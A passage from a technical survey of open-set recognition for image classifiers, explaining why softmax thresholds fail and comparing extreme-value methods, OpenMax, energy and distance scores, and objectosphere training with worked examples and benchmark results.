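The probabilities of the known classes now sum to less than 100%, and the remainder goes to "none of these". With $C=1$, the aeroplane's probability of being a cat drops from 82% to 5%, and 94% goes to "none of these", while the cat photograph still gets 74% for cat. But the constant does not grow with the features. If the features are five times those of the cat photograph, the cat logit is 10 and $\exp(10)$ is about 22,000, so a constant of 1 makes almost no difference and the input again gets 99.9% for cat. The accepted region therefore still extends to infinity in any direction in which some logit keeps rising.

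A background class uses examples of other things to mark the limits of the known classes. If a nearest-class-mean classifier has cats around 0 and background examples around 5, the boundary lies at 2.5, and the classifier accepts everything below it as a cat, including −1,000. Adding a second background cluster around −5 limits the accepted region to between −2.5 and 2.5.

On a line, two other clusters are enough to enclose a class mean in this way. In $d$ dimensions, it takes at least $d+1$ clusters on suitable sides, so a network with 1,024 features would need at least 1,025. Even an enclosed region may extend too far beyond the training data. If the training cats lie between −1 and 1 but the classifier accepts anything from −2.5 to 2.5, the open space risk is 0.6, and a fox at 2 would count as a cat.

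Nobody can collect examples of every kind of input a system might receive. Scheirer and colleagues quote Zhou and Huang on this point: "All positive examples are alike; each negative example is negative in its own way." They also show that adding a single training example can tilt a boundary enough to move it a long way in regions far from the training data, so the label of a distant input may depend on which examples happened to be sampled.

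But they accept that training on many negatives suits problems where developers can sample the negative classes well, such as object detection, which often uses millions of negative examples from thousands of classes. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult trained deep networks with negative samples from some classes and reported significantly better handling of unknown inputs from several other datasets. Background data can therefore be useful, even though a background class doesn't in general bound open space risk.

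Some systems instead estimate uncertainty by training several networks and checking whether they agree. Suppose five networks each place the boundary between cats and dogs somewhere between −0.3 and 0.3. They may disagree on an input near 0, but at $x=5$ all five confidently answer "dog". With more dimensions, boundaries at slightly different angles get farther apart with distance, so the networks can also disagree about some remote inputs, but in other directions they agree however remote the input is. To pass the test, an uncertainty estimate would have to rise in every direction away from the training data, and thresholding such an estimate is much the same as thresholding an abating score.

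### Does Bayes' theorem need a closed world?

Bendale and Boult object to softmax partly because it normalizes scores, that is, forces them to sum to one over the known classes. They argue that with unknown classes around, one can't directly apply Bayes' theorem or the law of total probability to justify this. For a class $k$, Bayes' theorem states that

$$P(k\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid k)\,P(k)}{\sum_j p(x\mid j)\,P(j)}.$$

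The law of total probability requires the denominator in Bayes' theorem to include every class that could have produced $x$. A classifier can only sum over the classes it knows, so if some inputs come from other classes, the denominator is too small and the probabilities are too high. Jain, Scheirer and Boult (2014) conclude that an open set recognizer has access only to an unnormalized posterior, meaning class scores that need not sum to one. All the scores can then be low at once, as they should be for an aeroplane when the classifier knows no aeroplane class.

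Normalized scores also change when the list of classes grows. Suppose a system learns foxes as a third class, and the cat photograph with logits of 2.0 and 0.5 gets a fox logit of 1.5. Its softmax score for cat falls from 82% to 55%. An 80% threshold would have accepted the photograph before but now rejects it, even though the photograph and its cat logit are the same. Bendale and Boult raise this as a particular problem for open-world recognition, where new classes keep being added.

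Bayes' theorem also works in an open world. It needs a complete list of possibilities, and "cat, dog or something else" is always complete. The theorem is hard to apply there because nobody knows how common "something else" is or what features it will have.

In the earlier example, cats are around −1 and dogs around 1. Let 45% of inputs be cats, 45% dogs and 10% unknown, with a guess that the unknown inputs are spread evenly from −50 to 50. The theorem then gives "unknown" sensible probabilities of 0.5% at $x=1$ and 94% at $x=5$. Guessing a spread from −5,000 to 5,000 instead cuts the probability at $x=5$ to 14%, even though the training data are the same.

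The point at which "unknown" becomes more probable than "dog" moves much less, from about 4.2 to about 5.4, because the density of dogs falls so steeply. In a case this simple, even a rough guess would probably give a usable recognizer. But the even spread has to stop somewhere, for the same reason that the 2013 definition needed a ball. Beyond that point the density of unknown inputs is zero, so the theorem again gives "dog" for every input.

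Some statistical models reserve probability for classes that have not yet appeared. A Dirichlet process, for example, sorts data into clusters without fixing the number of clusters in advance. After $n$ observations, it assigns a probability of $\alpha/(n+\alpha)$ to the next one starting a new cluster, where $\alpha$ is a parameter of the model. With $\alpha=1$ and 99 observations, this is 1%.

Geng and colleagues describe a recognizer built on a hierarchical version, in which several groups of data can share clusters. Each known class is one group, and the whole batch of test inputs is another. The method models each group as a mixture of an unknown number of subclasses and clusters all the groups together. If the batch contains foxes, they can form a cluster that neither the cats nor the dogs share.

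This method is Bayesian but doesn't assume that the list of classes is complete, so Bayesian reasoning doesn't always require a closed world. The method still needs a prior assumption about where new clusters are likely to lie, which serves the same purpose as the even spread from −50 to 50. Bendale and Boult are still right to warn, more narrowly, that normalizing over the known classes alone gives misleading probabilities when other classes exist.

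### When the space itself is bounded

All these objections to confident errors in remote space assume that an input's features can lie far from the training data. Jafarzadeh and colleagues argue that the features of all images fit in a finite box. They also point to networks that use L2 normalization, which rescales every list of features to length 1. All the features then lie on the surface of a sphere, at most 2 units apart, so no input can be 5,000 units from the nearest cat. Multiplying an input's features by five before this step doesn't raise its softmax score either, because the rescaling undoes the multiplication.

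Confining features to a sphere makes bounded open space risk trivial under some meanings of "bounded" but not others. Under the 2013 formula, every recognizer's risk is at most 1 in any space, so a bound on that number alone is always trivial. Requiring the accepted region to be finite in size rules out some recognizers in an infinite space, but every region on a sphere meets the requirement. Bendale and Boult's theorem gives a stronger guarantee, that a threshold exists for any level of risk the developer chooses, and this remains useful on a sphere.

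With two features, the sphere is a circle. Suppose the training cats and the training dogs each occupy 30 degrees of it. A nearest-class-mean classifier without a threshold accepts all 360 degrees, of which 300 are open, so its risk is 0.83. With a threshold that accepts a 40-degree arc around each class, 20 of the 80 accepted degrees are open, and the risk is 0.25. Both recognizers are "bounded", but the first would label an aeroplane on the far side of the circle as a cat or a dog, while the second would reject it.

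Thresholds help less when the features of known and unknown inputs overlap, a problem that Jafarzadeh and colleagues stressed, citing Dhamija and colleagues. If foxes produce features inside the dogs' 30 degrees, those features are not in open space, so the formula doesn't count them. A recognizer that accepts exactly the two training arcs has an open space risk of zero but could still label every fox a dog.

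Even outside the training region, a lower risk doesn't always mean fewer mistakes, because the integrals count every unit of open space equally, while real unknown inputs may cluster in a few places. If the training cats on the earlier line run from −1 to 1 and all the foxes lie at 1.2, a recognizer that accepts −1 to 1.5 has a risk of 0.2 and accepts every fox. One that accepts −3 to 1.1 has a higher risk, 0.51, but rejects them all.

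A suitable threshold on an abating score still guarantees that the recognizer will reject any input whose features are more than a certain distance from those of every training example. This holds even for classes nobody foresaw, without any assumptions about what they look like or how common they are. Softmax thresholds and background classes generally offer no such guarantee. But the distance is measured between features, so the recognizer will reject an aeroplane only if the network gives it features unlike those of cats and dogs.

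## Classifiers built from distances and extreme values

An abating score needs a rule for how fast it falls with distance. The formula $e^{-t}$ uses the same rate for every class, even though cats may vary much more than goldfish. Boult and his co-authors developed five classifiers that use the training data to set the edge of each class: the W-SVM, the PI-SVM, the specialized SVM, the Extreme Value Machine and OpenMax. All but the specialized SVM use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values.

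### Where a class ends

Suppose a system measures how far each of 1,000 training cats lies from the average cat. Most distances are near 10, and the largest few are between 15 and 18. Whether an animal at distance 19 could be a cat depends on how quickly distances become rarer beyond 15. A bell curve fitted to all 1,000 distances is a poor guide because its shape depends mostly on the hundreds of cats near 10. The same curve would fit another class with the same average and spread but no members beyond 16. It makes more sense to fit a separate curve to the most extreme values, known as the tail.

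Extreme value theory supplies the form of that curve. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett theorem, does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. Take the largest value from each of many large samples, then shift and rescale these maxima. If their distribution settles down as the samples grow, it must have one of three forms: Gumbel, Fréchet or reversed Weibull. For the smallest values of something with a lower limit, such as a distance, the form is the Weibull distribution. The probability that such a minimum is no larger than $x$ is

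$$F(x)=1-\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{x-\tau}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}\right]\qquad (x>\tau).$$

The distribution starts at $\tau$, $\lambda$ sets its scale, and $\kappa$ sets how abruptly $F$ climbs from 0 to 1.

The theorem does not specify how many training examples belong to the tail. It also concerns a single extreme from each sample, while these classifiers fit a Weibull distribution to several extreme values from one sample. A related theorem about values beyond a high threshold seems closer to that practice, and *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification* (2018) presents classifiers based on each theorem. In either case, the fitted curve describes only the known classes, so it can show that an input would be unusual for a cat but contains no information about unknown classes such as foxes.

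### Support vector machines that can reject

The earliest of these methods grew out of the 1-vs-Set machine, the slab described in 2013. According to *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018), the machine's substitute for open space risk includes the sum $r+1/r$, where $r$ is the slab's width divided by the width needed for the class's training examples. This sum is lowest at $r=1$, so it penalizes slabs that are too wide or too narrow, but even a slab of the right width is unbounded.

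The later machines use curved boundaries. A support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel gives an input $x$ the score

$$f(x)=\sum_i y_i\,\alpha_i\,e^{-\gamma\|x_i-x\|^2}+b .$$

Each $x_i$ is a training example, and $y_i$ is 1 if it belongs to the class of interest and −1 if not. Training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the bias $b$. Only examples with non-zero weights, the support vectors, affect the score, and their influence fades with distance from the input at a rate controlled by $\gamma$. Developers train one machine per class, using all the other known classes as negative examples, and a positive score counts as a vote for the class.

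The W-SVM, introduced in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, adds a one-class machine in front of this model. The one-class machine, trained only on examples of the class itself, first checks whether the input is close enough to them. If it is, the ordinary machine produces a score, which two curves convert into probabilities. A Weibull fitted to the lowest scores of the class's own examples gives the probability that the input belongs to the class. A reversed Weibull fitted to the highest scores of the negative examples gives the probability that it does not belong to the other known classes. The W-SVM multiplies the two probabilities and outputs the class with the highest product, or "unknown" if that product is below a second threshold.

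This design bounds the accepted region because of its one-class model, not its Weibull curves. *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2016) explains that the one-class model rejects any sufficiently remote input before the curves are applied. The second threshold is also hard to set, because Geng and colleagues give it as half the openness of the problem, which a user can't know. With 15 letters in training and 26 in the test, the threshold is 0.07 under the older openness formula. If the test contains no unknown classes, it is zero.

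*Multi-class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion*, by Jain, Scheirer and Boult, introduces the probability-of-inclusion SVM (PI-SVM), which needs less computation because it drops the one-class model and the curve for the negative examples. The method takes an already trained RBF SVM for each class and collects the positive scores of that class's training examples. It then fits a Weibull distribution to the lowest of these scores, which come from the examples nearest the boundary. A new input's probability of inclusion is $F$ at its own score, multiplied by how common the class is. The PI-SVM outputs the most probable class, or "unknown" if that class's probability is below a threshold. Jain and colleagues leave the negative examples out of the probability model because ruling out one class doesn't show that an input belongs to another.

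Boult's laboratory at UCCS, the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, describes the W-SVM as generally more accurate than the PI-SVM but needing more computation. The PI-SVM also lacks the W-SVM's guarantee. Far from every support vector, the sum in $f(x)$ approaches zero, so the score approaches $b$. If $b$ falls in the range of scores used to fit the Weibull, remote inputs can pass the threshold. For example, if $\tau=0$, $\lambda=0.5$ and $\kappa=2$, a bias of 0.4 gives every sufficiently remote input a probability of about 47% before any adjustment for how common the class is, while a bias of −0.4 gives a probability of zero.

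The specialized SVM removes this problem at its source and has no Weibull stage. Mendes Júnior and colleagues proved that an RBF machine accepts only a bounded region if its bias is negative, and an unbounded one if its bias is positive. (At exactly zero, the result depends on the data.) Their machine therefore minimizes

$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_i\xi_i+\beta b .$$

The first term favours a wide margin between the classes, and the second penalizes training examples on the wrong side of it. The third term is new and pushes the bias down. During tuning, the developers discard every setting that leaves the bias at zero or above. They have no proof that the remaining settings will also give a negative bias on the full training set. If one doesn't, they recommend retraining with a larger $\beta$, though they never had to do this in their experiments.

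Ordinary RBF machines often have a negative bias already, because when one class is trained against all the rest, the negative examples outnumber the positive ones and tend to surround them. The paper shows an exception in which a ring-shaped class has two other classes inside it. No negative examples lie outside the ring to limit it, so the bias is positive and the machine accepts everything far from the training data.

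### The Extreme Value Machine

Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, dispense with the support vector machine and fit Weibulls to distances between training examples. For each training cat, the method finds the nearest examples of other classes and halves the distances to them. The halfway point is where a boundary would lie if the cat and that example were the closest pair. A Weibull fitted to these half-distances estimates where the margin around this cat ends. The probability that a point at distance $d$ from the cat is still inside it is

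$$\Psi(d)=\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{d}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}\right].$$

With $\lambda=2$ and $\kappa=4$, $\Psi$ is 94% at a distance of 1, 37% at 2 and 0.6% at 3. A new input's probability of being a cat is the highest $\Psi$ from any training cat, or the average of the few highest. If no known class has a probability that reaches the threshold, the classifier outputs "unknown". Each $\Psi$ is an abating score, which falls toward zero with distance, so any positive threshold keeps the accepted region bounded.

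When the shape $\kappa$ is 1 or 2, the formula has the same form as an exponential or Gaussian kernel, respectively. Rudd and colleagues got very poor results on a test with unknown letters when they fixed $\kappa$ at these values instead of fitting it.

Storing a curve for every training example would take a lot of memory, so the method keeps only some of the examples. If one cat's curve gives another cat a probability of at least 50%, the first covers the second. A greedy algorithm repeatedly keeps the example that covers the most uncovered ones, until every example is covered. The examples it keeps are the extreme vectors. For the first 50 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the algorithm kept 16,309 of 64,817 examples. On a letter-recognition task without unknown classes, accuracy was 96% with every example and 92% with a tenth of them. Pruning also limits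 the model's size when developers add classes later.

A weakness of using half-distances is that the reach of a class depends on its neighbours, not on how much its own members vary. Suppose a system knows only cats and aeroplanes, and the nearest aeroplanes are 20 units from a certain cat. The half-distances are then around 10. With $\lambda=10$ and $\kappa=4$, a fox 4 units from the cat gets a 97% probability of belonging to the cat class. If the system also knew dogs 3 units from the cat, $\lambda$ would drop to about 1.5 and the fox's probability would be almost zero. The method therefore works best when some known classes resemble the unknown ones.

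### OpenMax

OpenMax adapts a deep network that has already had ordinary training. It uses all the network's logits for an image, which Bendale and Boult call the image's activation vector. The first two steps are preparation, and the rest of the procedure is run on each new image.

1. For each class, average the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly. This gives a mean activation vector, with one number for every known class.
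2. Measure how far each of those images lies from the mean of its class, and fit a Weibull to the largest distances. The original experiments used 20 per class.
3. For a new image, take the $\alpha$ classes with the highest logits (10 in the experiments). Use each class's Weibull to turn the image's distance from the class mean into a probability $F_i$ that it is an outlier.
4. Multiply the logit of the class ranked $i$ by the weight $\omega_i=1-\frac{\alpha-i}{\alpha}F_i$. The top class can lose up to 90% of its logit, and the tenth loses nothing.
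5. Add up the amounts removed, and use the total as the logit of an extra class, "unknown". Apply softmax to all the classes, including this one.
6. Reject the image if "unknown" is the most probable class, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

Step 4 uses $F_i$ where the paper's printed formula has $\exp[-(\cdot)^\kappa]$. The printed formula would discount typical images the most, so step 4 follows the paper's verbal description instead.

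Suppose an image has logits of 6, 2 and 1. Ordinary softmax gives the first class a probability of about 0.98. If the image is far from that class's mean, the weights might be 0.2, 1 and 1. The logits become 1.2, 2 and 1, and the 4.8 removed from the first becomes the logit for "unknown", which gets a probability of about 0.90. The first class's probability drops to about 0.02.

The logit for "unknown" grows with the other logits, unlike the constant that Matan and colleagues added to the softmax denominator. If the first logit were 30 and its weight still 0.2, that logit would fall to 6 and the other 24 would go to "unknown".

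Distances between lists of logits are useful because logits for related classes tend to rise together. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for great white sharks and whales, but barely raises those for baseballs. Fooling images, which are artificial images that networks confidently misclassify, usually raise one logit without the related ones, which puts them far from the class mean. A photograph of a shark that is not among the known classes is harder to reject, because its pattern may be close to that of a known shark. Bendale and Boult acknowledge this. They kept the ordinary probability threshold in the last step partly to reject unknown images that lie near a class mean but have low logits overall.

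OpenMax can fail badly when the top logit is negative. The aeroplane in the earlier example had logits of −3.0 for cat and −4.5 for dog. With weights of 0.2 and 1, the cat logit rises to −0.6 and "unknown" gets −2.4. OpenMax then gives "cat" a probability of 84%, slightly higher than the 82% from softmax. The proof that OpenMax limits open space risk relies on its output changing in one direction with distance, which happens only if the discounted logits are positive. The theory behind the Weibull is also weaker here, since the Fisher–Tippett theorem gives a reversed Weibull for the largest of a set of bounded distances.

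### The original experiments

Most of the original tests used datasets that ordinary classifiers handled well, with some of the classes withheld from training. For example, standard support vector machines reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits. Their accuracy dropped sharply, even with a rejection threshold, when Jain and colleagues trained them on six digits and tested them on all ten.

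| Method | Dataset | Known classes | Unknown classes | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI-SVM | Letter | 15 | up to 11 | best F-measure of the methods tested |
| PI-SVM | MNIST | 6 | up to 4 | best F-measure of the methods tested |
| Extreme Value Machine | Letter | 15 | up to 11 | close to W-SVM, which was slightly ahead |
| Extreme Value Machine | ImageNet | 50 to 200 | up to 200 | well ahead of Nearest Non-Outlier, an earlier distance-based method |
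| Specialized SVM | about 20 datasets | 3 to 12 | the rest | first on most measures |
| OpenMax | ImageNet | 1,000 | 360, plus fooling images | F-measure of 0.595 |

Jain and colleagues also tested object detection, in which a classifier picks out one class from everything else. They used 532,400 images from 88 classes, and the PI-SVM's F-measure was 12% to 22% higher than the 1-vs-Set machine's. In the tests on letters, both the PI-SVM and the Extreme Value Machine used openness to set their thresholds, as the W-SVM does.

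Mendes Júnior and colleagues tested the specialized SVM on ten random sets of known classes for each dataset and each number of known classes. The PI-SVM and the Extreme Value Machine did nearly as well, even though the PI-SVM is not guaranteed to bound the region it accepts. Bounding this region seems to have made little difference on these datasets, perhaps because few test inputs lay far from all the training data. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 results may be too favourable to all the methods, because the networks that supplied the features had trained on all ten classes, including those the test treated as unknown. The researchers avoided this for ImageNet.

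Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early deep network that classified about 57% of ordinary ImageNet test images correctly. They used 50,000 images from the 1,000 known classes, 15,000 from unknown classes and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than the best softmax threshold did, and 9,847 more than the unmodified network. Their F-measure counts two kinds of error, wrong answers on known images and acceptance of unknown or fooling ones. On this measure, a network with AlexNet's accuracy that never rejected anything would score about 0.53, so OpenMax's score of 0.595 is a modest gain. Half of the images to be rejected were fooling images, which OpenMax was especially good at catching, so the gain on real photographs of unknown classes may well be smaller.

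### Tail size and distance

The choice of tail size can affect the results as much as the choice of method. Jain and colleagues found that using 5% or 20% of the data as the tail could change recognition accuracy by 15% to 20%, and that different models needed different percentages. They considered cross-validation too unstable for choosing the percentage, so they set the tail of each class to 1.5 times its number of positive support vectors, reasoning that support vectors already mark the boundary. Any multiplier from 1.25 to 2.5 worked about equally well.

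Rudd and colleagues used a form of cross-validation that leaves out whole classes to imitate unknown ones. It selected a tail of 75 examples for Letter and 33,998 for ImageNet. The ImageNet tail is about half the training set, which is hard to regard as extreme. They argue that the 4,096-feature space used for ImageNet has many more directions in which an example can lie on the boundary than Letter's 16-feature space, and they report 0.17 tail examples per feature per class on both datasets. That figure is right for ImageNet with 50 classes, but for Letter, 75 examples spread over 16 features and 15 known letters give 0.31. The result is close to theirs, at 0.18, only if all 26 letters are counted. Even if both figures were right, two datasets would be weak support for a general rule.

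A longer tail made OpenMax reject more images of every kind. Beyond 20 examples per class, the harm from wrongly rejecting known images outweighed the benefit of catching more unknown ones. Bendale and Boult recommend tuning the tail size and threshold together, using training images plus a sample of images from outside the known classes. How well the tuned system works then depends partly on how well that sample represents the inputs it will receive in use.

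The choice of distance measure can also undermine the guarantee. The Extreme Value Machine performed poorly on ImageNet features with straight-line distance, so Rudd and colleagues switched to cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two lists of features. Bendale and Boult point out that a cosine distance doesn't produce a compact abating score, because two points can lie in the same direction and still be far apart. The Extreme Value Machine therefore no longer had a bounded accepted region in the original feature space in its largest test. OpenMax avoids this problem by using a mixture of cosine and straight-line distance.

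### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to refine the Weibull approach. *MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2023), for instance, describes its Weibull calibration as more effective than earlier Weibull methods. But in more recent comparisons, OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine show little advantage over simpler methods. *COSTARR* (2025) describes both as interesting ideas that did not perform much better in experiments than a good ordinary classifier.

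*Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) compares OpenMax with a threshold on the highest softmax probability, using networks trained in the same way. Under one kind of training, two OpenMax scores were 49.6 and 67.8, against 50.1 and 66.7 for softmax. Under another, the largest gap was about 3 points in favour of softmax, on a score with a spread of about 12 points. Most of the other scores were nearly identical. On this evidence, OpenMax's Weibull stage added very little.

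Modelling each class separately may still be worthwhile without extreme values. *GHOST* (2025) models each class with Gaussian distributions. With a large modern network, it scored 0.887 on one set of unknown images, compared with 0.828 for the softmax threshold. On another set, it scored slightly lower than the threshold, at 0.827 compared with 0.832. Neither comparison includes OpenMax.

The features probably limit all these methods more than the choice of curve does. A network trained only to separate cats from dogs need not preserve what distinguishes a dog from a fox, and fitting a Weibull distribution can't restore a difference the features have lost. Better features also help a plain softmax threshold, which may be why the advantage these methods had over it with AlexNet is so hard to find in later comparisons.

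## Scoring unknown inputs with a deep network

Some methods score how familiar an input is using values a trained network computes, without changing the network. The simplest applies a threshold to the softmax output. Others use the logits or distances between features.

### What the scores measure

Four scores use only the logits $\ell_k$ and the softmax outputs $\hat p_k$ for each class $k$. The table gives their values for two images in a problem with three known classes.

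| Score | Formula | Logits (2, 0, 0) | Logits (10, 8, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | $\max_k \hat p_k$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_k \hat p_k \log \hat p_k$ | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Maximum logit | $\max_k \ell_k$ | 2 | 10 |
| Negative energy | $\log\sum_k \exp(\ell_k)$ | 2.2 | 10.2 |

Entropy measures how evenly the softmax output is spread over the classes. It is 0 when one class gets everything and about 1.1 when three classes get equal shares, so high entropy suggests an unknown input. For the other three scores, a low value does. (The energy itself is $E(x)=-\log\sum_k\exp(\ell_k)$, which is low for familiar inputs.)

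The first two scores can't tell the images apart, just as softmax couldn't tell the aeroplane from the cat. *ETran* (2023) spells out how maximum softmax relates to the maximum logit and the energy:

$$\log \max_k \hat p_k = \max_k \ell_k - \log\sum_k \exp(\ell_k).$$

The right-hand side is about −0.24 for both images because the subtraction removes the overall level of the logits, the only thing that differs between them. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a real example in which a known image and an unknown photograph of a house number have maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

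Maximum logit and negative energy are usually close, since they differ by at most the logarithm of the number of classes. The gap is larger when several logits are high together. Logits of (2, 2, 2) and (2, 0, 0) have the same maximum, but their negative energies are 3.1 and 2.2, so under the energy score an image that resembles all three classes equally counts as more familiar than one that resembles only the first. That is reasonable for a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog, but it may also lead the system to accept a fox as familiar when it was never trained on foxes.

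*ETran* presents energy as a measure of how common an input is in the training distribution, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that it is one. Adding 5 to every logit of one image leaves its softmax output, and therefore its training loss, unchanged, but raises its negative energy by 5. The logit scores work in practice largely because networks tend to give unknown images shorter feature vectors, as Dhamija and colleagues observed, and shorter vectors usually produce smaller logits.

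The distance scores skip the logits. Let $z$ be the features of a new image. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from $z$ to the closest training example, or the average distance to the closest few, which is less sensitive to a single odd example. The Mahalanobis score measures distance to the nearest class mean, adjusted for how much the features normally vary in each direction:

$$M(x)=\min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_k).$$

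Here $\mu_k$ is the mean of class $k$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes the spread of training examples around their class means. Suppose the features vary independently in two directions, with a standard deviation of 3 in the first and 0.5 in the second. A point 3 units from the mean then scores 1 if it lies in the first direction and 36 if it lies in the second.

The Mahalanobis score treats every class as a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) points to another weakness: the score often rises with the length of the feature vector. Unknown images with short vectors can then look familiar, even though short vectors help logit scores detect them. Rescaling every vector to length 1 first makes these images easier to detect, and the paper reports better results with this change than with nearest-neighbour distance in every case it considered.

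### Setting the threshold

All these scores need a threshold $t$. For a score $S(x)$ that is higher for familiar inputs, the rule is to accept $x$ as known if $S(x)\ge t$ and reject it otherwise (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026, *One Model, Many Behaviors*). Entropy and the distances are lower for familiar inputs, so $S$ is the score with its sign reversed.

A developer can choose $t$ without any unknown inputs. For example, she can hold back 1,000 images of known classes from training, score them, and set $t$ at the 51st lowest score. The rule then accepts 950 of the 1,000. She needs to use held-back images because networks are typically more confident about the images they trained on.

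This procedure keeps the share of known inputs that the system rejects at about 5%, as long as the inputs in use resemble the held-back ones. A new camera could raise that share. The procedure doesn't control how many unknown inputs the system accepts, or what share of the accepted inputs they make up. Suppose FPR@95, the share of unknown inputs accepted when 95% of known inputs are accepted, is 65%. If 100 of 1,000 inputs are unknown, the system accepts 855 known and 65 unknown inputs, so about 7% of the accepted inputs are unknown. If 500 are unknown, it accepts 475 known and 325 unknown inputs, so about 41% are unknown.

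Many detectors have settings besides the threshold, and, as with OpenMax, tuning them may require examples of unknown inputs. Krumpl and colleagues used a validation set that included such examples.

### Ordinary classifiers against specialized methods

An early comparison of the scores gave discouraging results for those based on distance. Dietterich describes a test by Garrepalli, who trained a network on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and treated the other 20 as novel. Isolation forest splits the data at random and flags points that a few splits can isolate. Local outlier factor compares an input's distance to its neighbours with their distances to their own neighbours.

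| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.72 |
| Entropy | 0.68 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.67 |
| Isolation forest on the features | 0.51 |
| Local outlier factor on the features | 0.44 |

Isolation forest did no better than guessing, and local outlier factor did slightly worse.

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) asked whether specialized methods were worth using. Papers on open-set recognition usually compared a new method with a softmax threshold on a small network and reported a large improvement. Vaze and colleagues kept the small network but trained it longer, with more varied alterations of the training images and with label smoothing, which sets the training targets below 100% confidence. They then scored inputs by maximum logit instead of maximum softmax. ARPL+CS, one of the best specialized methods at the time, learns points that represent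 what each class is not and trains on artificial confusing examples.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, as published earlier | 0.677 | 0.577 | 0.790 |
| ARPL+CS, as published earlier | 0.910 | 0.782 | 0.930 |
| Softmax, better training | 0.901 | 0.827 | 0.928 |
| Maximum logit, better training | 0.936 | 0.830 | 0.946 |
| ARPL+CS, better training | 0.939 | 0.825 | 0.945 |

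Better training raised the average AUROC of the softmax threshold by about 0.14, and switching to the maximum logit added about 0.02. With the same training, the specialized method had no advantage. Much of the advantage reported in earlier papers seems to have come from comparisons with poorly trained baselines.

Vaze and colleagues also found that a classifier's accuracy on known classes predicts its AUROC on unknown ones, with a correlation of 0.95 on the standard tests. This figure pools several datasets, so it may partly reflect differences in their difficulty, since both scores are high on handwritten digits and lower on TinyImageNet. When all the known classes came from ImageNet, the correlation across networks of many designs was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99.

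Their explanation relies on calibration. A calibrated classifier is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. More accurate classifiers should be better calibrated, and so better at reporting low confidence when they should. But calibration is defined on inputs from the known classes, so it doesn't guarantee low confidence on an input from an unknown class, such as an aeroplane.

Krumpl and colleagues tested the correlation more strictly. They ran 21 detectors on each of 56 versions of one network, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. Detection improved with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.38) up to 76%, the accuracy of the standard version. Beyond that, it declined very slightly on average (−0.08), but some detectors, such as SCALE and ReAct, which adjust the network's internal activations before scoring, lost much more. Krumpl and colleagues attribute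 this to heavy regularization, such as blending pairs of training images, which compresses the features and narrows the range of maximum logits.

The two studies are compatible because the ResNets in the earlier one differed mainly in size, while Krumpl and colleagues held the size fixed and varied the training. A larger, more accurate network may well detect unknown inputs better, but a training trick that adds a point of accuracy may not improve detection.

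Krumpl and colleagues also showed that a softmax threshold partly detects the classifier's own mistakes. Its AUROC was 0.91 for separating unknown images from correctly classified known ones, but only 0.68 for separating them from misclassified known ones. The figures for nearest-neighbour distance were 0.89 and 0.84. A more accurate classifier makes fewer mistakes, so it could gain some of its advantage with a softmax threshold without being any better at recognising unknown images.

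### Training with known unknowns

All the scores so far work on a network that has only trained on known classes. Dhamija and colleagues changed the training itself, using known unknowns. Their entropic open-set loss for an input $x$, with $C$ known classes, is

$$J_E(x)=\begin{cases}-\log \hat p_c & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to known class } c,\\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{C}\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{C}\log \hat p_k & \text{if } x \text{ is a known unknown.}\end{cases}$$

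The first line is the ordinary training loss. The second is lowest when all softmax outputs are equal. If a cat-and-dog classifier gives a photograph of a bridge 82% for cat and 18% for dog, this second loss is 0.96, and at 50% each it falls to 0.69.

One way to make all the outputs equal is to make the features zero. (This holds for networks that compute logits as plain weighted sums, with no added constants.) It isn't the only way, so Dhamija and colleagues added a term that acts on the length of the feature vector directly. The result is the objectosphere loss:

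$$J_R(x)=J_E(x)+\lambda\begin{cases}\max(\xi-\|z\|,\,0)^2 & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to a known class},\\[2pt] \|z\|^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is a known unknown.}\end{cases}$$

The loss penalizes known inputs whose feature vectors are shorter than $\xi$ and known unknowns whose feature vectors have any length above zero. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much these penalties count. The table shows the average effect in a small network for handwritten digits that used handwritten letters as known unknowns. The unknown test images came from classes absent from training. The highest possible entropy with ten classes is 2.30.

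| Training loss | Feature length, known | Feature length, unknown | Entropy, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 94.9 | 32.3 | 0.32 |
| Entropic open-set | 50.1 | 1.5 | 1.98 |
| Objectosphere | 76.8 | 2.2 | 2.03 |

The next table shows the practical gain, measured as the share of known images that the network both accepted and classified correctly while wrongly accepting 1% of unknown images.

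| Known classes | Unknown test images | Softmax | Background class | Entropic | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Devanagari characters | 7.8% | 75.3% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
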